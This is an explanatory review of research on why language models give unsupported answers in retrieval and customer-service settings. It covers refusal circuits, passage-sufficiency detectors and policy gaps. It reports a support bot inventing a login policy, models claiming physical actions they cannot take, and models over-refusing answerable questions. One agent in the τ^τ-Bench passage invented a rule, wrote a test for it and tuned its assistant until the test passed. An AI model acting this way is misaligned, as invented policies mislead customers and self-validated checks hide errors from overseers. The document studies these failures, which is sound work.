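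Not every model declines by default, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 correctly, answered 402 wrongly and declined 147. All 147 declined questions were about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year. Kazei found a feature for opening a refusal but none for making something up. Answering seems to be this model's default, though a recent date can trigger a refusal. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude and declined 97.5% of the recent-event questions that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei attributes the difference to post-training.

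Kazei also sampled 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly and pushed its hidden state towards refusal just before it wrote its first word. With a strong enough push, all 30 replies opened in the style of "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only 30% of them were refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without touching the hidden state, produced refusals at about the same rate. The push therefore controls how the reply opens, but the model can still go on to answer.

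### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen and colleagues also measure the choice just before the first word, but they ask which parts of the model produce it. They study ten open-weight models from five families, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

Before writing a token, a model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. The researchers listed 17 tokens that typically open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot", and treated all others as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is the gap between the best token of each kind:

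Δ = (highest logit among answering tokens) − (highest logit among abstaining tokens)

If "The" scored 14 and "Unfortunately" scored 11, the margin would be 3 and the model would lean towards answering. A negative margin means it leans towards abstaining. Unlike Kazei's forced openings, the openings a model chooses for itself are a good guide to the rest of the reply. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

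The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the margin distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The mean was 0.81 over 30 combinations of model and benchmark, and the lowest was 0.64. Even so, 27% of unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or above, which means the model leaned towards answering them. Both results can hold because a question can have a much lower margin than most answerable ones and still be above zero.

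Since each layer adds to the hidden state, the margin also breaks down into a sum:

Δ = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K

Each v is the contribution of one component, either an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, or an MLP sublayer, which processes the information at each position. κ is the remainder. A positive v pushes towards answering and a negative one towards abstaining. Llama 3.2 3B was asked an open research question about whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of multiple sclerosis. A single sublayer contributed +8.27 to a total margin of +7.94, and the model answered yes.

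To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each of the 72 to 87 most promising candidates in a model a dial between 0 (off) and 1 (on). The procedure has three stages:

1. Tune the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from those settings, continue tuning while pushing every dial towards 1.
3. Return to the settings from stage 1 and continue tuning while pushing every dial towards 0.

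A component that makes no difference moves in whichever direction it is pushed. The researchers call a component commitment-promoting if it stays on when pushed towards 0, and abstention-promoting if it stays off when pushed towards 1. These two kinds of component form the commit-abstain circuit, which contains between 2% and 12% of a model's components.

Over roughly the first 80% of layers, contributions push towards answering, even on questions the model will correctly decline. On those questions, the margin in favour of answering then falls sharply. On questions the model will wrongly answer, the margin keeps rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then falls too little to drop below zero. Components that promote answering also tend to sit in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining.

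Nguyen and colleagues then tripled the output of the abstention-promoting components, which cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models leaned towards answering from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even multiplying the output by 1,000 didn't eliminate the unsupported answers. Similarly amplifying the commitment-promoting components brought needless abstentions close to zero. The researchers conclude that the push towards answering can determine the outcome by itself, whereas the push towards abstaining only corrects it.

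The names of the two component types make this account look simpler than it is. The procedure sorts components by whether they push harder towards answering on answerable or unanswerable questions. A component that pushes towards answering on every question can therefore be labelled "abstention-promoting" if its push is stronger on the unanswerable ones. Switching off the commitment-promoting components should make models abstain more, but it moved 31.7% of test cases from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. Those components evidently help models recognise when to abstain. The rise and late fall of the margin doesn't depend on the labels, so it is better evidence for a correction that comes too late.

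### A classifier that reads the signal

If the components contain the information but the model loses part of it when adding them up, a separate program could read it first. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict from the contributions of the circuit's components whether a question was answerable. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, a gain of 12.2 points. A simple linear classifier gained 10.6 points from the same inputs, so most of the benefit comes from looking at the components separately.

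The average hides a large difference between questions answered from memory and questions that come with passages. KUQ has questions that nobody can answer, such as unsolved problems, and supplies no documents. SQuAD 2.0 supplies a passage on the right topic, but for the unanswerable questions the passage lacks the answer. MuSiQue requires facts from several documents, one of which is missing for the unanswerable questions. The table shows averages across the ten models on held-out questions, half of them answerable. Each cell gives the margin's result and then the classifier's, and the last two columns are derived from the published accuracy and recall.

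| Benchmark | Source of answers | Correct choices | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Memory | 71% → 92% | 35% → 8% | 24% → 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | One passage | 67% → 74% | 42% → 39% | 25% → 12% |
| MuSiQue | Several passages | 70% → 77% | 12% → 26% | 47% → 19% |

When models answered from memory, the classifier removed most of the unsupported answers. With passages in the prompt, it mainly helped by making models decline fewer questions they could have answered. Unsupported answers barely fell on SQuAD 2.0 and more than doubled on MuSiQue. A developer could set a stricter cut-off and accept more needless abstentions, but at the researchers' setting, the 12.2-point gain is weak evidence that the classifier prevents unsupported answers, the failure that matters most for a retrieval assistant.

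The benchmark labels are also imprecise. In one SQuAD 2.0 passage, many of the Labour Party's key figures lost their seats in a Scottish election, and the question is whose key figures returned to parliament. Ministral 3B replied, "Labour's key figures did not return." Nguyen and colleagues count this reply as unsupported because the question has no answer, even though the reply is supported by the passage and corrects the question's mistake.

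### Signals about supplied passages

A retrieval assistant needs a signal about whether its documents answer the question, which may differ from a signal about whether a name is familiar. *Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child and colleagues, 2026) tested directly for the document signal in 16 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters. The researchers took 2,391 questions from three existing datasets and replaced the names in the documents with invented ones, so that the models could not answer from what they had learned in training. Each question came in three versions with five documents each. One version included a document with the answer, one had only related documents that lacked it, and one had two documents that contradicted each other.

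For each model, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It identified the right version 69% to 91% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The signal was usually clearest in the middle layers. A classifier given only the words of the question and documents scored 36%, so simple word counts do not explain the result. When prompted to answer, decline or report a conflict, most of the models themselves scored close to 33%. Many smaller models answered every time.

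This is the best support for the view in a retrieval setting, because the hidden state held information about the documents that the replies did not reflect. But it doesn't establish that the models had already judged whether the documents were sufficient. The classifier learned from thousands of labelled examples and may have relied on something simpler. The version with an answer always included the document that belonged to the question, so the classifier could have been detecting how well the best document matched the question, which is closer to relevance than to sufficiency.

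The stronger models also fit the view less well. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 82% with its best prompt, the same as the classifier that read its hidden state. OLMo 3.1 32B, averaged over four prompts, correctly declined 97% of questions whose documents lacked the answer but correctly answered only 41% of those whose documents contained it. Its main problem with these prompts was excessive caution, so a model can fail to act on what its hidden state contains by declining answerable questions as well as by answering unanswerable ones.

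Chen and colleagues doubt that an assistant should rely on the answering model to judge whether passages are sufficient. They argue that sufficiency depends on the question and the passages, not on which model reads them. In their test on invented news stories, four methods that judged sufficiency from the model's generated answer scored between 0.503 and 0.520 at ranking sufficient passages above insufficient ones, where chance is 0.5. This result is compatible with that of Huq and colleagues, who read the model's hidden state before it answered. A gap may be detectable at that point even if the finished answer reveals almost nothing about it.

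Using the signal requires access to the model's hidden states. A developer who runs an open-weight model can attach a classifier to them, but a retailer that rents a model through a commercial service usually sees only the finished text.

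## The view that related but insufficient passages prompt an answer

A retailer that rents its model can still read the passages its search put into the prompt. On this view, those passages trigger unsupported answers. Text on the right subject looks like grounds for an answer even when it lacks the fact the customer asked for. The bed linen rule comes from the right shop, mentions returns and gives a number of days, so it looks like an answer about mattresses except that it covers a different product.

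### How to tell whether passages are sufficient

Most of this research builds on *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Google and two American universities. They define sufficiency for a question Q and the passages C that come with it:

(Q, C) is sufficient if and only if some answer A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C

"Plausible" means that A′ is the right kind of thing, such as a place when the question asks where someone was born. A system can apply the definition to live questions because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. A passage can also be sufficient under this definition even if it is wrong, as when the experiments in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replace the true answer with a false one.

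When judging whether passages are sufficient, a reader may combine facts from several of them but may not add connections that they lack. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not show which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that he took the train from Paris to Marseille, the reader can infer that he lives in France. Passages that are inconclusive or contradict each other count as insufficient.

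To apply the definition at scale, the researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and passages by hand and tested whether a model could reproduce the labels. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, matched their labels 93% of the time. Labels based on searching the passages for the known correct answer matched 81% of the time, and this method requires having the answer already.

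The labels have only two values. Mohammadi contrasts them with a 2026 benchmark that grades evidence on five levels, including partial support from which a reader can still infer the answer.

### What models did with insufficient passages

The table shows how five models from 2024 responded to the hand-labelled questions, of which 63 had sufficient passages and 52 did not. Each cell gives the shares of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, in that order.

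| Model | Sufficient passages | Insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% / 2% / 14% | 10% / 50% / 40% |
| GPT-4o | 83% / 5% / 13% | 23% / 62% / 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% / 11% / 3% | 10% / 54% / 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78% / 5% / 18% | 8% / 73% / 19% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% / 3% / 25% | 10% / 56% / 35% |

All five models abstained on at least half of the questions with insufficient passages, so they evidently detected many of the gaps, but they still gave wrong answers to 15% to 40% of these questions. On three larger question sets, which Gemini labelled, Joren and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to outnumber abstentions when the passages were insufficient, especially when a question needed facts from several passages.

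None of this shows that the passages caused the wrong answers, since the models might have guessed without them. The researchers argue for a causal effect because models abstained less once they had documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52.0%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. The researchers suggest that any text in the prompt may raise a model's confidence.

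That comparison is weak because many of the documents contained the answer, and abstentions should fall when they do. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), by two of the study's co-authors, reports a more striking difference. Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. But the 10.2% appears to cover all the questions and the 66.1% only those with insufficient passages, and those questions may well have been harder.

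A fairer test is to ask the same model the same questions with and without passages. When Thakur and colleagues did this with their *Minecraft* questions, retrieval raised correct abstentions from 17.1% to 56.4% on average. The simplest form of the view, that any passages make a model more likely to answer, is therefore wrong for those questions. A narrower claim, that passages closely resembling an answer have this effect, could still be true.

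Thakur and colleagues also have some evidence for the narrower claim. Each of their questions opens with a short scene from the game, such as a player riding a horse across the plains. A model wrote these scenes from older wiki pages. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned at least one of the passages used to write the scene. Those passages cover familiar parts of the game but don't contain the fact needed to answer the question. When the researchers removed the scenes, all ten models abstained more often. But they removed the scenes from both the search query and the prompt, so either the familiar passages or the familiar wording could explain the change.

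*The Distracting Effect* (2025) offers a way to measure the pull of a single passage. The prompt instructs the model to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage contains no relevant answer, and the measure is the probability that it does something else:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

Here q is the question and p is a passage without the answer. In practice, the method uses the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE". A page about mattress delivery that left the model 90% likely to decline would score 0.1, while the bed linen rule would score 0.8 if it left the model only 20% likely to decline. Because the question stays fixed, a difference in score between two passages must come from the passages, and the view depends on evidence of such an effect.

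### Checking the passages before the model answers

If insufficient passages are the cause, a system could check the passages and stop an answer that they don't support. Some answers from insufficient passages were right, so Joren and colleagues did not want to block them all. They used a simple statistical model to predict wrong answers from the sufficiency label and the model's confidence in its own answer. To measure confidence in open-weight models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and had the model judge whether they were correct. They asked commercial models for their two most likely answers, with a probability for each. A developer could then choose how much predicted risk of a wrong answer to accept.

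Using the label together with confidence, rather than confidence alone, raised the share of correct answers by more than 10 points for Gemma on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, when the system answered only its safest questions. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was more than 5 points when the system answered about 70% of the questions. The label did not improve Gemma's results on MuSiQue.

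Teaching the model itself to abstain went worse. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, replacing the answers to 400 that had insufficient passages with "I don't know". After this training, the model abstained on 2.2% of test questions, down from 11.8%, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

Chen and colleagues go further and argue that the system should judge whether the passages are sufficient before the answering model runs. They argue that training that rewards correct answers teaches a model the limits of its own knowledge, which may not match what the passages support. This training also has to be repeated for every new model. And a system that relies on the answering model to notice that the passages are insufficient must generate a full reply each time.

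In a test of whether models detect missing information, 12 open-weight models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters were told to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. Given 300 questions with insufficient passages, Microsoft's Phi-4 still answered 40.0% and the smallest model 99.3%. The average across the models was 63.6%. Five of the six question sets came from Wikipedia, so some of those answers may have been correct facts from memory.

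A fair test of a detector was hard to build. In SQuAD 2.0, counting how many of a question's words appear in the passage distinguishes a question that the passage answers from an unrelated one 99.3% of the time. When people had written the unanswerable question about that same passage, this method was right only 57.3% of the time, close to chance. Chen and colleagues therefore built matched pairs by swapping a needed passage for a related one, deleting a needed passage, or changing the question while keeping the passages.

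Their detector, RINSE, adds up three scores, each aimed at a different way for evidence to fall short:

- **Coverage.** The software cuts the question into short overlapping pieces and looks for the passage that best matches each piece. A piece with no good match suggests that the documents leave out part of the question.
- **Answer span.** A small question-answering model compares the best candidate answer in any passage with the option that there is none. This catches passages that stay on the subject without offering an answer.
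- **Reading together.** A 1.5-billion-parameter model reads the question with the five best passages, and the software measures how far its hidden state points in a direction typical of sufficient evidence. This helps when the answer depends on combining passages.

The last score resembles the signal that Huq and colleagues read from models' hidden states, but it comes from a separate small model, so a retailer could use it in front of a rented model.

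Larger sets of passages tend to get higher raw scores, so RINSE corrects for their number before adding:

s = Σ (hᵣ − cᵣ(n) − μᵣ) / σᵣ

In this sum, hᵣ is the raw score from component r, and cᵣ(n) is the part of that score expected from the number of passages, n, alone. The mean μᵣ and standard deviation σᵣ put the three components on one scale.

RINSE ranked the sufficient member of a pair above the insufficient one 83.7% of the time, averaged over the six sets. The best earlier method reached 74.6%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, using Joren and colleagues' prompt, reached 78.4%, but its answers were limited to yes or no, so between 26% and 57% of its pairs ended in ties. Ties counted as half right, which put it at a disadvantage against a detector with a graded score. On passages from ordinary search engines, RINSE and GPT-6 Luna were nearly level, at 81.3% and 80.0%. RINSE takes about 37 milliseconds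 per question.

RINSE scored lowest, 68.4%, on SQuAD 2.0, where people had written unanswerable questions using the passage's vocabulary. GPT-6 Luna scored 79.9% on the same dataset. If closely related passages are the most dangerous, a retailer would most need RINSE to work on questions like these, where it is least reliable.

RINSE, used as a gate in front of the 12 models, cut the share of insufficient cases they answered from 63.6% to 51.1%, but it also cut the share of answerable questions they answered from 86.1% to 78.3%. That is a modest gain for a detector that ranks pairs so well. Choosing between two sets of passages is easier than deciding whether one set is good enough, and a live assistant has only one set.

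A detector can also report what is missing. Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *S2G-RAG*, trained a small model to read the question and the evidence collected so far, decide whether the evidence is sufficient, and name any missing fact. If the question is which country the director of *Home Alone* was born in, the first search may find that Chris Columbus directed it but nothing about his birth. The model then names his country of birth as the missing fact, and the system searches for it. With keyword search, the method answered 43.3% of HotpotQA questions with exactly the expected words, compared with 32.7% for an earlier system that also searched in rounds. But the system searches at most four times and then answers with whatever it has. If the documents don't contain the missing fact, the system could identify the gap correctly and still make up an answer.

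### Invented answers about supplied documents

In the studies described so far, a model might be able to answer without the documents. Roig (2026) rules this out in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* by using invented facts. Roig, who works for the enterprise AI vendor Kamiwaza AI, fills a database with fictional entities and uses templates to generate documents from it. Because the database determines what the documents do and don't contain, software can score every reply without a human or model judge.

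Some of the questions are traps that ask about an entity that appears nowhere in the documents, or about a detail that a particular document leaves out. Roig put them to 35 open-weight models, each at four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The study used 172 billion tokens. The models received the documents directly, with no search step.

The table gives the share of trap questions for which models invented an answer, with each model at its best temperature. The medians are calculated from Roig's results for individual models.

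| Length of documents | Models tested | Lowest rate | Median rate | Median for the 11 models tested at every length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.2% | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.2% | 30.1% | 22.1% |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.3% | 41.0% | 41.0% |

Roig concludes that invention rises steeply with document length. The rise in the lowest rate partly reflects a change in which models were tested, because GLM 4.5, which had the lowest rate at the two shorter lengths, was not run at 200,000 tokens. The last column avoids this problem by comparing the same 11 models at every length. Their median rate changed little up to 128,000 tokens, then almost doubled at 200,000. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7.0% at the shortest length to 69.5% at the longest.

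This pattern fits the view, because a longer collection contains more material that resembles an answer. A general failure with long texts would explain it equally well. GLM 4.6's results suggest such a failure, since it also got much worse at finding facts that were in the documents, falling from about 95% correct to 58%.

Differences between models are harder to explain on this view. With 32,000 tokens of documents, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good at finding facts, at 91% and 90%. On the traps, GLM 4.5 Air invented answers 3.4% of the time and Llama 49.5%. Both models faced the same kinds of documents and questions, so related text cannot by itself explain why Llama invented answers so much more often. Roig attributes resistance to invention mainly to training, which would fit the scoring view.

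Roig's rates also combine the two kinds of trap. When a detail is missing from an existing document, as in the mattress case, the model has closely related text to draw on. It has less when the question is about an entity that appears in none of the documents. If related passages prompt answers, models should invent more often about the missing detail, but the combined rate cannot show whether they do.

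### Right answers from insufficient passages

In Joren and colleagues' study, the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient passages on the three larger question sets. The researchers sorted the reasons for these correct answers into eight types but did not count how common each was.

Three types involve luck. A guess has an even chance of being right on a yes-or-no question and about the same chance on a choice between two bands, and a model may happen to pick the intended reading of an ambiguous question. In another three types, the model uses parametric knowledge, which may supply the whole answer or the half missing from the passages. One example is a question about which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The passages list the film's actresses, but the role has to come from parametric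 knowledge.

In the other two types, the "insufficient" label itself may be wrong. Some questions need so much cross-referencing that the rater may call the passages insufficient when a patient reader could work out the answer. Others are simply rating errors. Mislabelling may matter a good deal, because Gemini labelled 55.4% of the MuSiQue questions insufficient although they came from the part of that set meant to be answerable. On the 52 questions that people had labelled insufficient, the models were right only 8% to 23% of the time. Those questions were chosen to be difficult, so difficulty as well as labelling may explain the lower accuracy.

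*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 114 questions about fictional companies, products and people, written in Japanese and translated into English. Sixty of the questions call for abstention. For 54 of those, the researchers removed the passages with the answer and left others that were related to the question, for example by sharing its keywords. The prompt told models to say so when they lacked evidence. The models handled between 60% and 95% of the 60 questions correctly in Japanese, and between 82% and 97% in English, so the related passages usually did not prompt an answer.

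A few questions came with an incomplete passage, such as a table cut off where the software had split the document. Most models abstained on these, but models often made something up when the question was ambiguous and seemed answerable from general knowledge. Itai and colleagues had only three questions of this kind, too few to measure a rate.

Whether a correct answer is a success when the passages are insufficient depends on what the assistant is for. Joren and colleagues want a model to answer when the passages and its parametric knowledge together contain enough information, so by their standard the answer about the sitcom role, which the model remembered, is a success. By Do Rosario and colleagues' standard, it is a grounding violation. A lucky guess on a yes-or-no question is not a success by either standard.

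*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) calls the remembered kind of answer "Correct but Unsupported". In its example, a model reads a biography of Shakespeare that mentions only *Hamlet* and correctly says he wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. To catch such answers, the paper suggests asking the question again without the documents, since an identical answer may mean the model ignored them. This check can raise false alarms, because a model may also remember a fact that its documents do support.

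## The view that models fill in what their instructions leave out

On this view, the model gives an unsupported answer because of a gap in the system prompt. The retailer has told the model to act as its shop assistant but has given it no rule about mattresses. A person in that job would know the rule or ask a colleague, and the model writes what such a person might say. It may take the number of days from the bed linen page, but it gives a number because the retailer hasn't told it what else to do.

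If this view is right, invented answers should occur mostly in cases nobody planned for. The retailer could then prevent them by writing better instructions, without changing its search or its model.

### Invented actions in service roles

The most direct evidence concerns invented actions rather than invented facts. In *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, Lee (2026) gave eight models a role at a venue, such as assistant at a bar or a water park. The system prompts didn't say what the assistant could and couldn't do, and the models had no tools, so they could only write text. When Lee described someone in trouble, one model playing a flight attendant's assistant offered to "gently fan your arm with my hand".

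Lee counted a reply as an invention if the model presented itself as the one acting, as in "I'll call the police". An offer to alert the staff counted, because the model had no way to reach them, but telling the user to alert them did not. Two people checked every label that a program had assigned, and they agreed on 98%.

Most scenes came in two forms, one in which a single person recounts what happened and asks for help, and one in which the people involved argue in front of the model. The study covers 13,600 sessions, with each of the 17 scenes run 100 times on each model.

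The table compares two of the conflicts. In one, two restaurant customers want the same table and nobody is hurt. In the other, partners fight, and in the version where both speak, one has attacked the other with a blade and caused a head injury. Each cell gives the share of sessions in which the model claimed an action it could not take.

| Model | Restaurant, one person speaks | Restaurant, both speak | Partners, one person speaks | Partners, both speak |
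|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17% | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 4% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 13% | 0% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 17% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 86% | 0% | 6% |

When both people spoke, the models invented an action in an average of 87% of restaurant sessions and 9% of partner sessions, although the fight between partners was far more serious. In the abstract, Lee describes the partner rates as at floor level in all eight models. That is too strong, since Gemini reached 40% in this version, as did Gemma in another version where both partners were equally to blame.

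### The coverage account

Lee attributes this behavior to gaps in training. Training for helpfulness teaches a model to respond to distress wherever it appears. For a few well-known dangers, such as partner violence, safety training also teaches it how to help when it cannot act, for instance by giving a crisis line number. A quarrel over a restaurant table has no such standard response, but the training to be helpful still applies. The model then infers its abilities from its role. A real restaurant assistant could fetch the manager, so the model says it will.

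If this view is right, making models more helpful without also telling them their limits should make them invent more. Lee predicts this but did not test it.

The water park scenes support the account better than the contrast with partners does, because the role and the form of the conversation stay the same in both scenes. When one person reported unwanted touching by a stranger, which resembles the harassment cases that safety training covers, Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok never invented an action. When one person reported an injury from a dispute over a poolside spot, these four models invented an action in 57% to 100% of sessions. The other four models fit the account less well. For example, Llama invented an action every time in both scenes, and Mistral never did in either.

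Lee also counted how often the models referred people to a crisis hotline, as a sign that they were using a trained response. When one partner described the fight, all eight models mentioned a hotline in 76% to 100% of sessions, and none invented an action. When both partners spoke, GPT, Grok, Llama, Qwen and Mistral never mentioned a hotline in the version with the blade, yet they invented actions in at most 6% of sessions, so the hotline response does not explain the low rate there. The models may have used some other trained response, since nearly all of them urged people to get medical help. A simpler possibility is that a fight between partners, as Lee describes it, involves no venue with staff whom an assistant might claim to call.

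The form of the conversation also matters a great deal. Averaged over six ordinary service scenes, every model invented more when both sides spoke. But those versions also included an argument not addressed to the model and instructions on how to lay out the reply. The layout instructions cannot be the whole cause, because they produced few inventions in the scenes with partners. However, a customer writing to a shop's assistant is usually alone in the conversation, and in that form the restaurant average was only 13%.

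Giving the model someone to hand the problem to helped in some cases. In a scene with a passenger burned by coffee, Llama claimed to act in 33% of sessions when the passenger was alone, but never when a crew member was present. Qwen's rate fell from 95% to 35%. But Gemma's rose from 87% to 98%, and Grok's rose from 0% to 100% as it began to describe giving first aid as if it could do so physically. Lee reads Grok's replies as deliberate role-play, which clearer limits might not stop if Grok's developer wants that behaviour.

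Lee wrote only one wording of each scene, so some of the differences may come from particular phrases. As a general remedy, Lee recommends telling models what they cannot do, but the experiment did not test this because no version of the prompt stated those limits. Lee also inferred coverage from the models' behaviour, having no access to their training data.

Lee's results do not show that the account applies to retrieval assistants, because Lee's models had no documents to read or cite and Lee observed the effect only in protective roles. The extension is still plausible, because a role can imply knowledge as well as abilities. A real shop assistant can call a manager and also knows the returns policy, so a model that infers from its role that it can call a manager might also infer that it knows the policy.

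### Cursor's login policy

In a public case of invented knowledge, Cursor's support bot, Sam, made up a policy in April 2025. Users found that switching between devices logged them out, and at least one wrote to ask why. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that an email from Sam called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

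Co-founder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and said the company was looking into a bug that logged users out. Some customers had reportedly cancelled their subscriptions by then.

A support team would not have prepared for this question, because the company itself was still investigating the fault. The bot's job was to explain Cursor to its users, and it produced an explanation that a software company might well give. Amiram Shachar, who runs the security company Upwind, described the general problem in much the same way as this view does. He told Goldman that without the right constraints, a model will "confidently" fill in gaps with unsupported information.

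Neither news account describes the bot's system prompt or the documents it could search. The bot may have had an abstention rule and not followed it, or it may have retrieved a page on login security and inferred more than the page supported. The case shows how convincing an invented policy can be, but not whether missing instructions caused the invention.

### Gaps in written policies

A retailer might try to solve the problem by writing a rule for everything. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, explain why that is hard. They compare the policy an organisation has written with the one it actually wants, and define the gap between them as

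Gap = {(σ, a) : π_spec(σ, a) ≠ π_req(σ, a)}

Here σ is a situation, such as a customer's booking and what she has said so far, and a is an action the model could take, such as issuing a refund. The written policy, π_spec, and the policy the organisation wants, π_req, each permit or forbid that action in that situation. The gap is the set of cases where the two differ.

They looked for gaps in τ-bench, a test in which a model serves simulated customers under a written policy, and found three types:

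- **Ambiguous scope.** An airline's travel insurance gives a full refund to customers who cancel for "health or weather reasons". A model treats the two reasons as a complete list and refuses a customer whose plans have changed, although the airline meant them as examples.
- **A missing exception.** A retailer lets customers exchange an item only for a different version of the same product. A customer with a broken chair wants the identical chair, and the written rule doesn't allow it.
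- **A false condition.** An airline offers compensation to customers who complain about a delay "and want to change or cancel". A customer who only complains gets nothing, although the airline meant to compensate her too.

Choi and colleagues built 30 new test cases from these gaps, three for each affected task, which implies that 10 of the 164 original airline and retail tasks had a gap. They searched only among tasks that four leading models consistently failed, so they may have missed other gaps. Some of the gaps they found are debatable. They started from places where the benchmark's expected answers contradicted its policy document, and other researchers had treated these contradictions as mistakes in the answers. For example, a rule allowing a refund for "health or weather reasons" reads naturally as a complete list, which would leave no gap.

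In these examples the models follow a written rule where the organisation would have wanted something else, rather than making up a rule. Choi and colleagues call this failure "compliant but wrong". It complicates the view that models fill in what their instructions leave out, because instructions seldom leave a topic out completely. The mattress customer's question falls between existing rules, and a model may apply the nearest one too widely. A retailer that adds more rules closes some gaps but also gives the model more rules to misapply in this way.

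PolicyBank, a proposed remedy, has a developer correct the model during test runs and stores what the model learns from each correction as a more precise rule. The method therefore depends on someone noticing wrong answers before customers do. Earlier memory systems, which treat the written policy as correct, succeeded on almost none of the cases where the policy had gaps. PolicyBank closed up to 82% of the distance between the model's performance and that of a human oracle who knows what the organisation really wants.

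Some rules are not in any document. In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can build a customer-service assistant from a company's records. On some tasks, the builder could learn 20 to 25 of the requirements only by asking a simulated client. The models asked at most four questions before they delivered the assistant. Assistants whose builders asked nothing scored 0.16 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.50 for those whose builders asked at least four. Better builders may ask more questions, so the questions need not account for the whole difference.

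One builder searched three times for a memo that the records mentioned, decided that the gap was "inherent to the task", and delivered the assistant without the figure. The client would have told the builder it was $2,500 if asked. Another builder could not find a slide deck that the records cited, so it made up the missing rule, wrote a test for it, and adjusted the assistant until it passed.

That last run is close to what the view describes, since the model lacked a rule it needed to finish its job and supplied one itself. But it is a single run, and a finished assistant in the same study behaved quite differently. Its builder had failed to give it information about the bank's current cards, and when asked to recommend a credit card, it replied that it had no verified catalogue of them.

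The invented rule also shows how a gap can become hidden. Once a builder writes a made-up rule into an assistant's instructions, the assistant is following its topic rule correctly when it repeats the made-up rule to customers. Comparing its replies with its instructions would reveal no error.

### What developers want when instructions are silent

Model developers also publish general guidance on how their models should behave, and this guidance applies when an organisation has written no rule of its own. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and the current version was issued on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI wants models to use good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", while staying faithful to what people intend.

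Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against two mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases their writers did not foresee, while one that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to developers' instructions, which would include the retailer's system prompt. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should look for other evidence of what the person wants and ask for clarification when needed.

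Other parts of the guidance deal with honesty. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises one of the values as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an earlier update, in August 2026, that added a section "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle unsupported premises. Lee finished testing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, before that earlier update.

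Together, these principles support the same reply to the mattress customer as an abstention rule would. If the model chose 30 days for the retailer, it would be privately deciding what the retailer wants, and if it stated that number as policy, it would misrepresent what it knows.

Most of this guidance consists of defaults. In an account of how the Model Spec works, OpenAI describes a small set of rules that nobody can override and a larger set that developers and users can change. A retailer therefore relies on the model's own judgment about mattresses unless it writes a rule for that topic.

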